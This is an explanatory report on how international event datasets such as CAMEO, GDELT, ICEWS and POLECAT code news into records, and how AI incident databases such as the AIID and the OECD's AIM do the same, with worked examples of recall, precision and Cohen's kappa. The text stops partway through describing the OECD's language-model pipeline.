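# International event datasets as a model for AI incident databases: coding schemes and how their accuracy is measured

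## What event data and AI incident databases are, and what it means for them to be accurate

Event data are structured records of political events, usually made by researchers from news text. Each record gives at least an actor, an action, a target and a date, so that people studying wars, protests or diplomacy can count and compare events. For AI incident databases, editors or software collect reports of events that implicate an AI system in harm and turn them into entries that people can search and count. Both kinds of dataset depend mainly on journalism, and their accuracy depends on how many events they miss and how many of their records describe something that did not happen or happened differently. Political scientists have measured these errors in event data for decades, while the work on AI incidents is much more recent.

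### Event data

Wang, Kennedy and colleagues (2016), writing in *Science*, give the example of a news sentence that reads "Secretary of State John Kerry complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". A coding program reduces it to three parts: US government, disapprove, Russian government. The record contains only these and the date, so it omits much of the sentence, including Assad and the subject of Kerry's complaint. "Disapprove" comes from an ontology, the fixed set of categories and fields that a record may contain. The ontology here is CAMEO, for many years the usual choice.

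The first large datasets of this kind date from the 1970s and include Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB). Human coders compiled both from news reports, using little more than the *New York Times*, according to Beieler (2016) in *Creating a Real-Time, Reproducible Event Dataset*. Schrodt (2012), in *Precedents, Progress and Prospects in Political Event Data*, estimates that a sustained human project yields about six events an hour once training and re-coding are counted as labour, and recalls that almost no new event datasets appeared between 1980 and 1995. Automated coders such as the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS), introduced in the 1990s, made the work much faster. Its successor, TABARI, could code about 5,000 sentences a second. In 2007 the US defence research agency DARPA started the Integrated Crisis Early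 Warning System (ICEWS), whose contractors gathered 6.5 million news stories about the Asia-Pacific region alone. Kalev Leetaru's Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT) followed in 2013. ICEWS now has an intended successor, POLECAT, which replaces CAMEO's more than 250 codes with 18 event types, according to *Toward Better Temporal Structures for Geopolitical Events Forecasting* (2026). Researchers have also begun to use large language models for coding, as in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (2026).

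Many datasets on armed conflict and terrorism are still coded by hand because they record far more about each event (the number of dead, the village, the weapon) than who did what to whom. Analysts use the automated datasets mainly for forecasting and daily monitoring, but they have also used GDELT to track wildlife crime and the rise in hate speech after Britain voted to leave the European Union.

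### AI incident databases

In November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to illustrate a record in DISC, the paper's corpus merging the three main public AI incident databases. The AI actor is Alphabet, which provided the system, and the AI subject, meaning whoever suffers the harm, is the student. Other labels place the harm in one of 24 risk types and state whether it arose in the system's capabilities, in its interaction with people or in its effects on society. The record has no real counterpart to the verb in an event record, because its main category describes a harm and the actor may not have done anything on the day of the incident.

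Human editors compile the AI Incident Database (AIID) to make harms from AI less likely to recur. They modelled it partly on the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) explains that an incident can be an alleged harm or a near harm, which is why the database has an entry for Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. One incident can have many reports, so in 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports. By 2026 it held 1,460 incidents, according to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026). The editors work from volunteers' submissions. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom happened to read an article about an incident and sent it in.

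The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository is also curated, and it includes controversies as well as incidents. It contains over 4,500 reports, according to *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026).

The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), is largely automatic. Language models sort clusters of news articles into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. Uber's cars running red lights, which the AIID lists as an incident, would be a hazard under these definitions.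 AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted. The OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of those that occur worldwide.

The OECD uses AIM in its own policy work, for instance in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. Allmendinger and colleagues matched incidents to company filings to see which harms firms disclose to investors. Many people would like to use the databases to track trends. Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk professionals, and 29 gave the highest possible rating to the need for better ways to estimate how different types of incident change over time.

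Trends are hard to infer from such data. DISC contains 9,001 incidents since 2016. RiskNet, which Zhang and colleagues built from the AIID, AIAAIC and hundreds of millions of news items in English and Chinese, groups its reports into 54,386 incidents over roughly the same years. RiskNet's count is about six times as high because the two teams searched different texts and used different rules for what counts as an incident and when two reports describe the same one.

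### From event to record

An event enters a dataset after a journalist reports it, the report enters the corpus (the body of texts from which a team codes), and a person or program makes a record. Errors occur at every step. Demarest and Langer (2019), in *How Events Enter (or Not) Data Sets*, classify them using a scheme borrowed from survey research. Errors of representation are events that are missing or wrongly included, while measurement errors are mistakes in the details of events that are present. Both kinds can be random or consistently biased in one direction. Consistent bias does more damage because more data will not average it out.

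Editors choose which events to report, and they are more likely to cover protests that are large, violent or have prominent participants. Newspaper reports may also contain errors, such as wrong crowd sizes, because activists overstate the number of people and the police understate it.

Next, researchers choose which reports to read. One well-known study of protest in four Western European countries used only the Monday edition of one newspaper per country. Search terms can also return irrelevant stories. When Schrodt's team searched for news about Jordan and its neighbours, they downloaded basketball stories about Michael Jordan. The set of sources can also change over time. GDELT has added sources over the years, and Wang and colleagues point out that this makes a sudden spike in its data hard to interpret.

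Finally, the coder may overlook an event, put it in the wrong category or record it twice. Automated coders are especially prone to errors with anniversaries. A story about a Second World War commemoration carries today's date, so a program that reads it sentence by sentence may record fighting between the United States, Germany and Japan as if it were happening now. Coding errors are the easiest to study, because the coding can be checked against the text. Schrodt warns that they need not be the largest errors, because the news contains only a tiny and far from random fraction of what happens in a day.

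AI incidents are harder to recognise than events such as riots, so they can be missed at an extra step before reporting. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel in which someone must first notice the harm and then recognise it as a failure of an AI system before any question of reporting arises. For example, a credit-scoring model might penalise residents of certain postcodes for years in a country where no journalist takes up the story, and the lender might replace it before anyone identifies the pattern. A chatbot that insults an American user is far more likely to be entered in a database. Even when a report does appear, it often lacks facts that an analyst would want, such as how many people the system harmed or how its operators had configured it. Paeth and colleagues note that some of this information no longer exists.

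### The measures of accuracy

To distinguish the measures, suppose that 100 AI incidents happen in a year. The corpus contains reports of 40 of them, and coders turn 30 of those into correct records. The coders also produce 10 false records, of things that did not happen or were not AI incidents. Let *W* be the relevant events in the world, *R* those that the corpus reports, *C* those that coders record correctly, and *F* the false records.

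| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source coverage | share of relevant events in the world that the corpus reports | *R* / *W* | 40 / 100 = 0.40 |
| Coding recall | share of relevant events in the corpus that become records | *C* / *R* | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |
| Real-world recall | share of relevant events in the world that become records | *C* / *W* = (*R* / *W*) × (*C* / *R*) | 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30 |
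| Precision | share of records that are correct | *C* / (*C* + *F*) | 30 / 40 = 0.75 |

The finished dataset has 40 records and the corpus reported 40 incidents, but only 30 of the records are correct, so comparing the totals would not reveal the coding errors. Even a flawless coder would raise real-world recall only from 0.30 to 0.40, because the other 60 incidents are not in the texts. If the next year also brings 100 incidents but the press covers 60 of them, the same coders would produce 45 correct records instead of 30, a 50% increase with no change in the number of incidents. Mengesha and colleagues make the same complaint about raw incident counts, which mix people's readiness to report with the spread of AI systems and the frequency of harm per use.

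Precision can also be measured for individual labels, and an average across them can hide large differences. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), a classifier that sorts incidents into categories of security risk has a precision of 93% in its two best categories and 13% in its worst. Duplicates need a separate rule, because a second record of the same event may describe its article correctly but is still an error for anyone counting events.

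Schema coverage is the range of facts that an ontology can express. It has no standard formula, but one can list the facts of interest and count how many the ontology can record. Douglass, Scherer and colleagues (2022) did this for nine datasets on international conflict in *Introducing ICBe* and found that only their own had a field for the size of a military force. Even a skilled coder could not record that fact in the other eight. One AI incident taxonomy used at the AIID lets annotators mark the cause of a failure as known or merely possible. Without that option, readers could not tell which causes were established and which were guesses.

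Cohen's kappa measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the coders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. Say two coders read 100 articles, each finds an AI incident in 80, and they agree on 90 articles. They would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of the articles, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.69. Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance predicts. A high kappa does not show that either coder is right, since two people who misread the codebook in the same way will still agree.

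### What a paper means by "recall"

Published "recall" figures are hard to compare because the word can mean coding recall, real-world recall, or the share of the information about an episode that the records contain.

Coding recall is the most common meaning, and *Corpus-Level Evaluation for Event QA* (2021) is a clear example. Annotators labelled all 21,391 sentences in 1,257 *Times of India* articles about Gujarat in March 2002, a month of widespread violence between Hindus and Muslims, so the total to be found in that corpus is known. *ICBeLLM* (2024) also reports recall in this sense, measured against an earlier human coding of crisis narratives.

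Someone worried about unreported harm wants to know real-world recall, which labelling inside a corpus cannot measure because *W* remains unknown. David Lazer, a co-author of the *Science* article, said in an account published by Northeastern University that if no newspaper or similar outlet reports an event, "it will not appear in any of these databases".

Douglass and colleagues use "recall" to mean the share of desired information that a sequence of coded events recovers, which depends on the schema's coverage as well as on the coder. They call it "poorly defined" for historical episodes. Only texts about the past survive, and the closer a historian looks at a crisis, the more events there are to find. AI incidents have this problem too. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Whether to count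 that as one incident or as one for each family is an editorial decision that greatly changes *W*.

Zhang and colleagues report two coding recalls in the same table, for different steps of one pipeline. The step that picks out AI-related articles by keyword has a recall of 0.9557, measured on 9,561 articles already listed in the AIID and AIAAIC. The step in which a language model decides whether an article describes an AI risk has a recall of 0.9717, measured on 2,000 articles that people labelled. Because other editors had already found every article in the first test, the 0.9557 does not measure how much of the relevant news coverage the pipeline finds, though it can be mistaken for that.

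Part of the confusion arises because two disciplines work on event data. Olsen, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest*, observe that language researchers tend to label stretches of text while political scientists build databases of events, so the two groups measure recall against different things. "Ground truth" is also used inconsistently. In the abstract of *Measurement of event data from text* (2025), it means the actual circumstances of an event, but a few pages later it means what the text says about the event.

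Methods for checking accuracy differ in how many of the steps between an event and its database record they can test. Agreement between coders tests only the last step, coding, while a comparison with police or military records can test every step from the event onward. The following sections start with checks on coding and move toward checks against the events themselves.

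## How event datasets turn a news sentence into a coded record

### CAMEO's categories and actor codes

Schrodt and colleagues at the University of Kansas created CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations) for a single research project on how third parties mediate international disputes. They found the categories of the older WEIS scheme vague, overlapping and too centred on states. According to the *CAMEO Event Data Codebook* page from Schrodt's firm, Parus Analytics, they merged the WEIS categories that a computer could not reliably tell apart and added finer ones for mediation and violence. Other teams later used CAMEO for subjects well outside mediation. Beieler (2016), in *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data*, attributes its success largely to the phrase dictionaries that came with it, which had taken two decades to build. A team that wanted a different ontology would have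 had to write its own dictionaries.

Every action falls under one of 20 top-level categories, numbered from 01 (make public statement) to 20 (use unconventional mass violence), and each further digit narrows the meaning. Code 14 is protest, 141 is a demonstration or rally, and 1411 is a demonstration for a change of leadership. Codes that end in 0 are mostly for texts that don't support a more specific code. Researchers often collapse the 20 categories into four, which separate conflict from cooperation and words from deeds. Beieler cites evidence that these four are enough for accurate forecasts.

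Many sentences could fit several codes, so the *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) gives rules for choosing. If a sentence says a government "will attack," the coder records a threat, because the attack hasn't happened. The coder records an accusation of war crimes as an accusation, whether or not anyone committed the crimes. If one leader threatens two countries, the coder makes two records. If two presidents agree on something, the coder also makes two records, one in each direction, so even correct coding will produce more records than there were events.

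Actor codes consist of one to three groups of three letters. The first group usually gives the country and the second a role. USAGOV is the United States government, and LBNREB is an armed rebel group in Lebanon. Some codes carry dates because roles change. Israel's Labor Party is ISRGOVLBA for the periods when it was in government and ISROPPLBA (opposition) otherwise. The codebook has a separate code, RAD, for words like "extremist", which one reporter may use because a group is armed and another because it is very conservative. Schrodt and Yilmaz advise coders to avoid RAD where they can.

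### The Kerry sentence in a dictionary-based coder

Suppose PETRARCH2, an open-source program of this kind, receives the sentence from the *Science* article in which John Kerry "complained about Russia's support of Syria's Bashar al-Assad". It first parses the sentence, that is, works out its grammatical structure. The subject is "Secretary of State John Kerry", the verb is "complained", and the rest depends on the verb.

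Next, the program looks up the verb phrase in a dictionary that lists phrases under each CAMEO code. "Complained about" belongs under category 11, Disapprove. Wang and colleagues give only the category, but the codebook's definitions suggest code 110, which covers complaints that fit nowhere else. Code 114 would be wrong because it is for official complaints, such as a protest note from one government to another.

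The program then looks up the actors in a second dictionary. Kerry's code is USAGOV in a story from 2014, but it should be USAOPP in one from 2005, when he was a senator from the party out of power. The codebook assigns individual legislators to government or opposition according to who controls the executive. "Russia" is coded as RUS. Wang and colleagues reasonably give the target as the Russian government, but a country name on its own normally gets no role code. In a worked example by Schrodt, where Iraqi leaders criticise Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants, Turkey is coded as just TUR.

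Schrodt's example yields two records from one sentence, one for the criticism and one for the bombing. Wang and colleagues give only one for the Kerry sentence, where Russia's support appears as a noun, not a verb. Assad could also be coded, as SYRGOV, but the record holds only one target, so the program must use the grammar to choose Russia. A cruder program that took the last actor named would record American disapproval of Syria, which was real at the time but is not what the sentence reports.

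The finished record looks like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Date | the day of publication |
| Source | USAGOV |
| Action | 110 (disapprove, not specified below) |
| Target | RUS |
| Goldstein score | −2.0 |

Dictionary coding is simple and fast, and when a record is wrong, a researcher can usually find the phrase responsible and correct it. But the program cannot record events whose phrases are missing from its dictionaries. If "complained about" were missing, the program would not record Kerry's complaint. Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues (2023) point out in *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* that CAMEO's open-source verb dictionary had no phrases for sexual assault, roadside bombing or demands for a change of policy, even though CAMEO has a code for each. An analyst who found no roadside bombings in data coded with that dictionary could not tell from their absence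 whether any had occurred.

Verb phrases are also hard to code because their meaning depends on context. "Rolled into town" means one thing after "an aid convoy" and another after "an armored column", so someone has to write a separate pattern for each. The work is slow; fifteen Arabic-speaking students needed 750 hours in total to translate 9,000 verb patterns, and the actor dictionary took hundreds more.

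### The Goldstein score

Analysts often want a single number for how hostile two countries were in a given month. The Goldstein scale, which Joshua Goldstein devised for WEIS, supplies one by giving each type of event a value from −10 (most hostile) to +10 (most cooperative). Schrodt's *CAMEO SCALE* (2007) assigns values to the CAMEO codes in the same way. A military retreat scores +10, humanitarian aid +7.4, a demand −5 and an air attack −10. Every code under Disapprove scores −2.0, so Kerry's complaint gets the same score whether it is coded 110 or 114.

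The values look more precise than they are. In *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale*, Schrodt (2007) admits that he made them, like the original scale, "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching". He copied values from WEIS where the two schemes had matching codes and filled in the rest by judgement. Another project, IDEA, had already tried surveying experts, but their estimates never converged. Schrodt argues that small changes in the values do not affect results, which seems fair, but some of the oddities are large. For example, a peaceful rally scores −6.5, which makes it more hostile than arresting or deporting people, at −5.

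The UK's statistics office, the ONS, notes that the score depends only on the type of event, so a rally of ten people gets the same score as a rally of ten thousand. Adding up scores can also be misleading, since five complaints total −10, the same as one car bombing.

The code numbers also changed between versions. In Schrodt's scale of March 2007, code 016 is an empathetic comment and scores +3.4. In the codebook of September 2007, 016 is a denial of responsibility, which the scale lists under another number with a score of −5. Anyone who matched the two files by number would therefore score a hostile act as a friendly one.

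### GDELT and ICEWS

The two large automated datasets, GDELT and ICEWS, both use CAMEO, but their makers had different aims. In *GDELT and ICEWS, a short comparison*, a 2013 blog post for Predictive Heuristics, Michael Ward explains that the ICEWS team wanted a chronology of events, while GDELT was closer to a catalogue of everything the media reported. GDELT's event count grew with the volume of news, but the ICEWS count stayed fairly stable.

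| | ICEWS | GDELT |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | a fairly constant set over nearly 25 years | a growing set, with little explanation of what was added and when |
| Software | ACCENT, a program from the company BBN that was not public in 2016 | pattern matching with dictionaries, as of 2016 |
| Published with each record | publisher, story number and sentence number, but no text or link | usually a link to an article (since April 2013), numbers of articles and sources, average tone, map coordinates |
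| Documentation | CAMEO codebook, actor dictionaries, an evaluation of the coder | manuals, codebooks and lookup files |

ICEWS is better suited to comparisons over time because its set of sources is constant. GDELT's wider set includes more non-Western news, but in one of the abstracts collected in Parus Analytics' *Automated Coding Papers*, Schrodt argues that extra sources can add a lot of noise when software does the coding, though they do almost no harm when people do it. A person can ignore a garbled fifth account of a battle, but a program may turn it into another record. Neither ICEWS nor GDELT was built to remove duplicates.

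It is hard to establish exactly how the ICEWS software worked. Wang and colleagues wrote in 2016 that it had recently moved to machine learning, while Beieler wrote the same year that ACCENT and PETRARCH2 worked in roughly the same way. The team did publish its dictionaries, which list named actors such as the Free Syrian Army and generic ones such as "students", with affiliations that change over time (Boschee, Lautenschlager and colleagues, *ICEWS Dictionaries*). The public files also included an evaluation of ACCENT (Cooley, *Read and Clean ICEWS Coded Event Data*). Outsiders could therefore study the coding rules in detail but could not run the program.

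Outsiders also could not easily check individual ICEWS records. The fields listed in *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python* (2015) identify the story and even the sentence, but a reader without access to the original archive cannot look them up. GDELT records are easier to check. Wang and colleagues examined 431,549 of its protest records up to July 2014 and found a valid link for 344,481, or about 80%. The links let them test GDELT's precision but not its coding recall, because a link exists only for an article that has already produced a record.

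It is unclear how GDELT finds its articles, according to Devec's *Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone*, a wiki entry that lists the dataset's fields. Users also have to do a great deal of processing themselves. In *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data News Repositories*, Hoffmann describes extracting protests in six European countries from GDELT, which involved collecting further data, machine translation, dictionary searches, a trained classifier and human coding. Two teams that both cite GDELT may therefore have analysed quite different data.

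### PLOVER and POLECAT

A single CAMEO code often combines several facts. The four-digit protest codes combine five forms of protest (demonstrations, hunger strikes, strikes or boycotts, obstruction and riots) with four aims (a change of leadership, policy, rights or institutions), which makes 20 codes. The codes for aid are more scattered, with providing it, asking for it, promising it, demanding it, refusing it, threatening to cut it and cutting it each in a different top-level category.

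PLOVER, the Political Language Ontology for Verifiable Event Records, records an event's type, mode and context separately. A hunger strike over corruption, for example, would have the event type PROTEST, the mode "hunger strike" and a context label for corruption. A researcher can then find every hunger strike, or everything to do with corruption, without compiling a long list of codes.

*Leveraging Codebook Knowledge with NLI and ChatGPT for Zero-Shot Political Relation Classification* (Hu, Skorupa Parolin and colleagues, 2023) lists 16 root categories in PLOVER, whereas the earlier forecasting paper that introduced POLECAT lists 18 event types. Hu and colleagues' mapping from CAMEO to PLOVER drops public statements and appeals, and merges investigations and disapproval into one category, ACCUSE. Kerry's complaint would be an ACCUSE event with the mode "disapproval".

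Hu and colleagues use "mode" differently, to mean whether an event has happened, may happen in future or did not happen. They give the example of President Obama providing military aid to Israel, planning to provide it, stopping it or intending to stop it. Each version needs a different code, although the two actors and the subject are the same. PLOVER's manual suggests labels for this sense of mode but does not define them strictly. When a paper reports how well a program identifies "modes", readers need to check which sense it means.

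POLECAT uses PLOVER, and its software replaces the dictionaries with models that learn from examples. Schrodt's slides put the requirement at 250 to 500 training examples per category. Halterman and colleagues explain the steps:

1. Filters remove datelines, financial news, articles that cover several stories at once and stories mainly about crime. They also delete sentences with a negated verb, so that a treaty someone did not sign does not become a signing.
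2. A language model decides which types of event the document reports. There is a separate classifier for each type.
3. Simpler classifiers add the mode and the context.
4. Another model answers questions about the text. For the sentence "Hindu nationalists rioted against Muslim shops in Delhi last week", the software asks who rioted, then whom the Hindu nationalists rioted against, and then who rioted against the Muslim shops. It combines the answers to decide who was the actor and who was the recipient.
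5. The software matches named people and organisations to Wikipedia articles and places to the Geonames gazetteer. It gives each actor a role, such as government or military, and works out the date from phrases such as "last week".

The new software handles several problems with dictionary coders. It can recognise paraphrases that nobody has listed. It processes whole documents rather than single sentences, so it can take a town's name from the second sentence when the first mentions only "northern Afghanistan". This also makes it less likely to create several records from one story. It resolves dates, which should reduce errors with stories about anniversaries. Each actor has a Wikipedia identity, so researchers can study individual ministers or rebel groups, whereas earlier coders returned only a category such as "government".

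The classifiers find too many events, so the team stores every positive result but publishes only those with scores above a high threshold. The classifiers also infer events that the text does not mention. If police disperse a protest, the model may record that the police mobilised, since they must have done so to be there. A human reader would probably agree with that inference, but it means that POLECAT contains far more mobilisations than ICEWS because of how events are coded, not because more mobilisations took place. A researcher also cannot correct such a mistake by editing one line of a dictionary.

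Preparing the texts can remove events, and the published records would not show that they were missing. In the version that Halterman and colleagues describe, the software uses only the first 1,024 characters of each story, so it will miss an event that a journalist mentions only near the end. The crime filter could also discard a political killing that the newspaper had reported as an ordinary murder.

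### Human-coded datasets with narrower rules

The two best-known human-coded datasets on political violence would both exclude a diplomat's complaint. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program's Georeferenced Event Dataset (UCDP GED) has the stricter rule. UCDP (2017) defines an event as the use of armed force by an organised actor, against another organised actor or against civilians, that directly kills at least one person at a specific place. This excludes battles in which nobody dies and murders by people acting alone.

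ACLED (Armed Conflict Location and Event Data) has broader inclusion rules than UCDP GED. It covers political violence, demonstrations and what it calls strategic developments, and it does not require a death, so it includes peaceful marches that UCDP GED leaves out. Unlike CAMEO records, which identify a source and a target, ACLED records have an "actor 1" and sometimes an "actor 2", and actor 1 is not necessarily the aggressor. Reading the two fields as source and target would sometimes reverse who attacked whom.

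These rules partly explain why the datasets differ so much in size. Douglass and colleagues count 17.5 million events in ICEWS for 1995 to 2020, about one million in ACLED for 1997 to 2023, and 128,000 in UCDP GED for 2015 to 2022. The ICEWS total includes duplicates.

A narrow rule, such as one that includes only fatal events, makes a dataset's accuracy easier to measure. Two researchers can usually agree on whether a report describes a death, and deaths may also appear in hospital or police records. It is much harder to count the acts of disapproval that took place in the world last year, or to find an independent list of them. However, the dataset leaves out the threats and failed talks that came before the killing.

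### ICBe's nested events

Douglass and colleagues' ICBe dataset has a much more detailed ontology. They began with 471 narratives, written by scholars, of international crises between 1918 and 2017, and listed their verbs and names. They then grouped the verbs into a set of behaviours that human coders could manage. Coders could write in a missing behaviour, and the team added eleven, including propaganda, after coding had begun. The final data contain 12 kinds of thought, 13 kinds of speech and 94 kinds of action.

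One behaviour can contain another. One offer during the Cuban Missile Crisis was that the Soviet Union would remove its missiles from Cuba if the United States removed its missiles from Turkey. ICBe codes the offer as a speech act that contains two actions, each with its own actor and place. CAMEO has codes for offers and for withdrawals, but a record with only a source, an action and a target cannot show that one withdrawal was conditional on the other. If the Kerry sentence were coded as ICBe codes the offer, Kerry's complaint would be the speech act and Russia's support for Syria the action inside it, so the record would include the subject of the complaint.

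CAMEO's four broad classes already separate verbal from material acts, so Douglass and colleagues overstate the difference when they write that no other event data distinguish thoughts, speech and actions. ICBe's main addition is thoughts. The American discovery of the missiles in Cuba in 1962 changed the course of the crisis, and a dataset limited to what governments said and did could not record it. Thoughts are also the hardest behaviours to observe. The ICBe coders could record them because the narratives they coded draw on archives and interviews, which a news report from the same week could not have used.

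The coders read each narrative sentence by sentence and recorded up to three events per sentence. For each event, they chose first between thought, speech and action, then between armed and unarmed, and then the specific behaviour. Each crisis usually had two expert and two novice coders. ICBe kept a label only if at least one expert had chosen it and a majority of either the experts or the novices agreed. Each event is linked to its sentence, although coders could use the rest of the narrative to work out, for example, whom a pronoun referred to. Readers can therefore check an ICBe record against its source text, which they can't do in ICEWS because the news text is under copyright. Coding in this detail takes a lot of labour, so the method suits a few hundred carefully written histories better than a daily stream of news.

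### Which datasets still receive updates

According to slides by Schrodt, ICEWS ended on 11 April 2023 and POLECAT replaced it that month. The source texts remain available to US government users but not to the public. *POLECAT Documentation* describes a dataset that draws on more than a thousand sources in seven languages, is updated hourly and is released publicly every week. It describes how the service is meant to run, so it does not establish that releases continued through late 2026. The documented coverage begins in 2018, although Halterman and colleagues planned to go back to 2010. A study of the past 25 years would have to join ICEWS to POLECAT, changing the ontology and the software partway through.

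The GDELT Project describes its event data as real-time and offers the raw files for free, but this general description does not confirm that the data was updated in late 2026. ACLED promises weekly updates for more than 200 countries and territories. ICBe is a historical dataset that ends in 2017.

GDELT Cloud's *Event Coding* states no affiliation with the GDELT Project, although the newer service's name suggests that it is the successor to GDELT's event data. Its main ontology, CAMEO+, keeps CAMEO's numbers and labels for political events but uses GDELT Cloud's own definitions. It also adds domains such as health, infrastructure and technology, the last of which includes events involving AI. GDELT Cloud's records come from clusters of articles about the same story rather than from single sentences. A language model extracts facts such as the number of deaths, with a reason for each, and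 a published formula turns these facts into scores. For a violent event with *d* deaths, the magnitude is 2 + 2 log₁₀ *d*, up to a maximum of 10, so one death scores 2 and a hundred deaths score 6. The Goldstein score, which does not reflect the number of deaths, remains for conflict and some political events, but GDELT Cloud leaves it blank for everything else, including technology.

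## How AI incident databases turn reports into records

An event coder usually starts from a sentence. Recording an AI incident starts from one or more articles and requires deciding, before filling in any field, whether anyone suffered harm and whether an AI system helped cause it. Human editors make those decisions at the AIID, while the OECD uses language models. Allmendinger and colleagues also use language models in DISC, but with much stricter rules about evidence than the OECD's.

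### Human editors at the AIID

The AIID held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). When a volunteer submits an article, an editor checks it against the existing incidents and either attaches it to one of them or creates a new one. Reports of a later lawsuit, recall or apology normally go under the original incident.

The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions to ask before they create an incident record. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal link between the system and the event, harm or credible near harm, and at least one source that supports the essentials. For the causal link, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A leak of employees' data from a company's AI project is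 out of scope if it was caused by ordinary poor access controls rather than the AI. A chatbot outage is also out of scope unless it does real damage, regardless of how many users complain.

The AIID counts near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects the problem and shuts itself down usually does not. The AIID will therefore hold fewer near misses from companies whose safeguards work. This is reasonable for a database of failures, but it makes the AIID a poor measure of how often systems go wrong.

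Some reports raise concerns about an AI system but describe no harmful event. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes at least nine reports about Israeli forces using facial recognition on Palestinians at checkpoints. The editors were waiting for a known misidentification before creating an incident. The paper proposed a second category, the "issue", for harm that has yet to occur or be detected. It also proposed "variants", which are further events with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If the checkpoint system misidentified fifty people, editors could enter the first case as an incident and the other 49 as variants. They would not have to write a full entry for each variant, but a count of incidents alone would include only one of the fifty cases.

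For each incident, editors write a title and a description of about 500 characters and choose a date. They then name the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the people harmed or nearly harmed, and the systems involved. They usually pair a specific name with a broader class, such as Waymo with "automated driving system developers", so users can find similar cases. They must not guess the developer from a chatbot's style or market share.

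Two of these conventions make the records harder to analyse:

- Editors leave a field blank instead of entering "unknown", and they need not fill in the systems field when they revise an old record for some other reason. A blank can therefore mean that no source names the system or that nobody has looked.
- The AIID records public allegations without ruling on them. Editors signal doubt with words such as "reportedly" in the title, but no separate field shows how well established the harm is, so a researcher who wants only proven cases has to read the entries.

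Editors may also create one incident for a whole disinformation campaign and another for a single deepfake within it, if both are useful to readers. This helps people find the deepfake, but a simple count of incidents includes it twice.

### Taxonomies added afterwards

The AIID's basic fields do not classify harms. Other groups have used separate taxonomies to classify harms in some of the incidents. One taxonomy comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists the taxonomy's fields, which include severity, type of harm, intent, the system's level of autonomy, lives lost and the cause of the failure. Two annotators independently classified each of about 100 incidents, and others reviewed their work.

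CSETv0 has five levels of severity, from negligible to critical, but each of the upper levels includes near misses. "Severe" harm, for example, can mean that a few people died or that they almost did. A separate field records whether the harm actually happened. Trained annotators chose "harm caused" for 41 incidents, "near miss" for 15 and "unclear" for 44, so they could not tell whether harm had happened in almost half of the incidents.

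CSET's later taxonomy separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. Paeth and colleagues reported in 2024 that it covered 214 incidents. They found it inherently difficult to tell whether an intangible harm had definitely occurred or only could have.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a collection of published AI risks. Its taxonomy covers more of the AI Incident Database because Simon Mylius generated the labels automatically. The database's *MIT* page shows labels for 988 incidents. Each of these incidents falls into one of seven risk domains and a narrower subdomain. Other fields record whether a human or an AI was the main cause, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether the outcome came before or after the system's release.

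Similar fields in the two taxonomies measure different things. In MIT's data, 416 of the 988 incidents (42%) are labeled intentional, while in CSETv0, 4 of 100 are labeled "deliberate or expected". CSETv0's field records whether the system behaved as the people responsible for it expected, whereas MIT's records whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing some goal. The incidents also differ, and MIT's include 193 cases of fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. For both reasons, the two figures do not show that deliberate misuse has grown tenfold.

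*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that no taxonomy covers the whole AIID. The paper does not object to having several taxonomies, since one can describe causes and another harms, but anyone who wants to classify every incident the same way has to redo the coding.

### Language models at the OECD

AIM does not depend on volunteers to find articles. Event Registry, a news-monitoring platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters, which it calls events. AIM takes the clusters tagged with AI-related concepts such as facial recognition, about 1,000 a day. The OECD introduced the current method in November 2024 and described it as follows in September 2025:

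1. GPT-4o mini, a small language model, reads a summary of each cluster and discards those that seem unrelated to AI incidents or hazards.
2. The larger GPT-4o classifies the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events.
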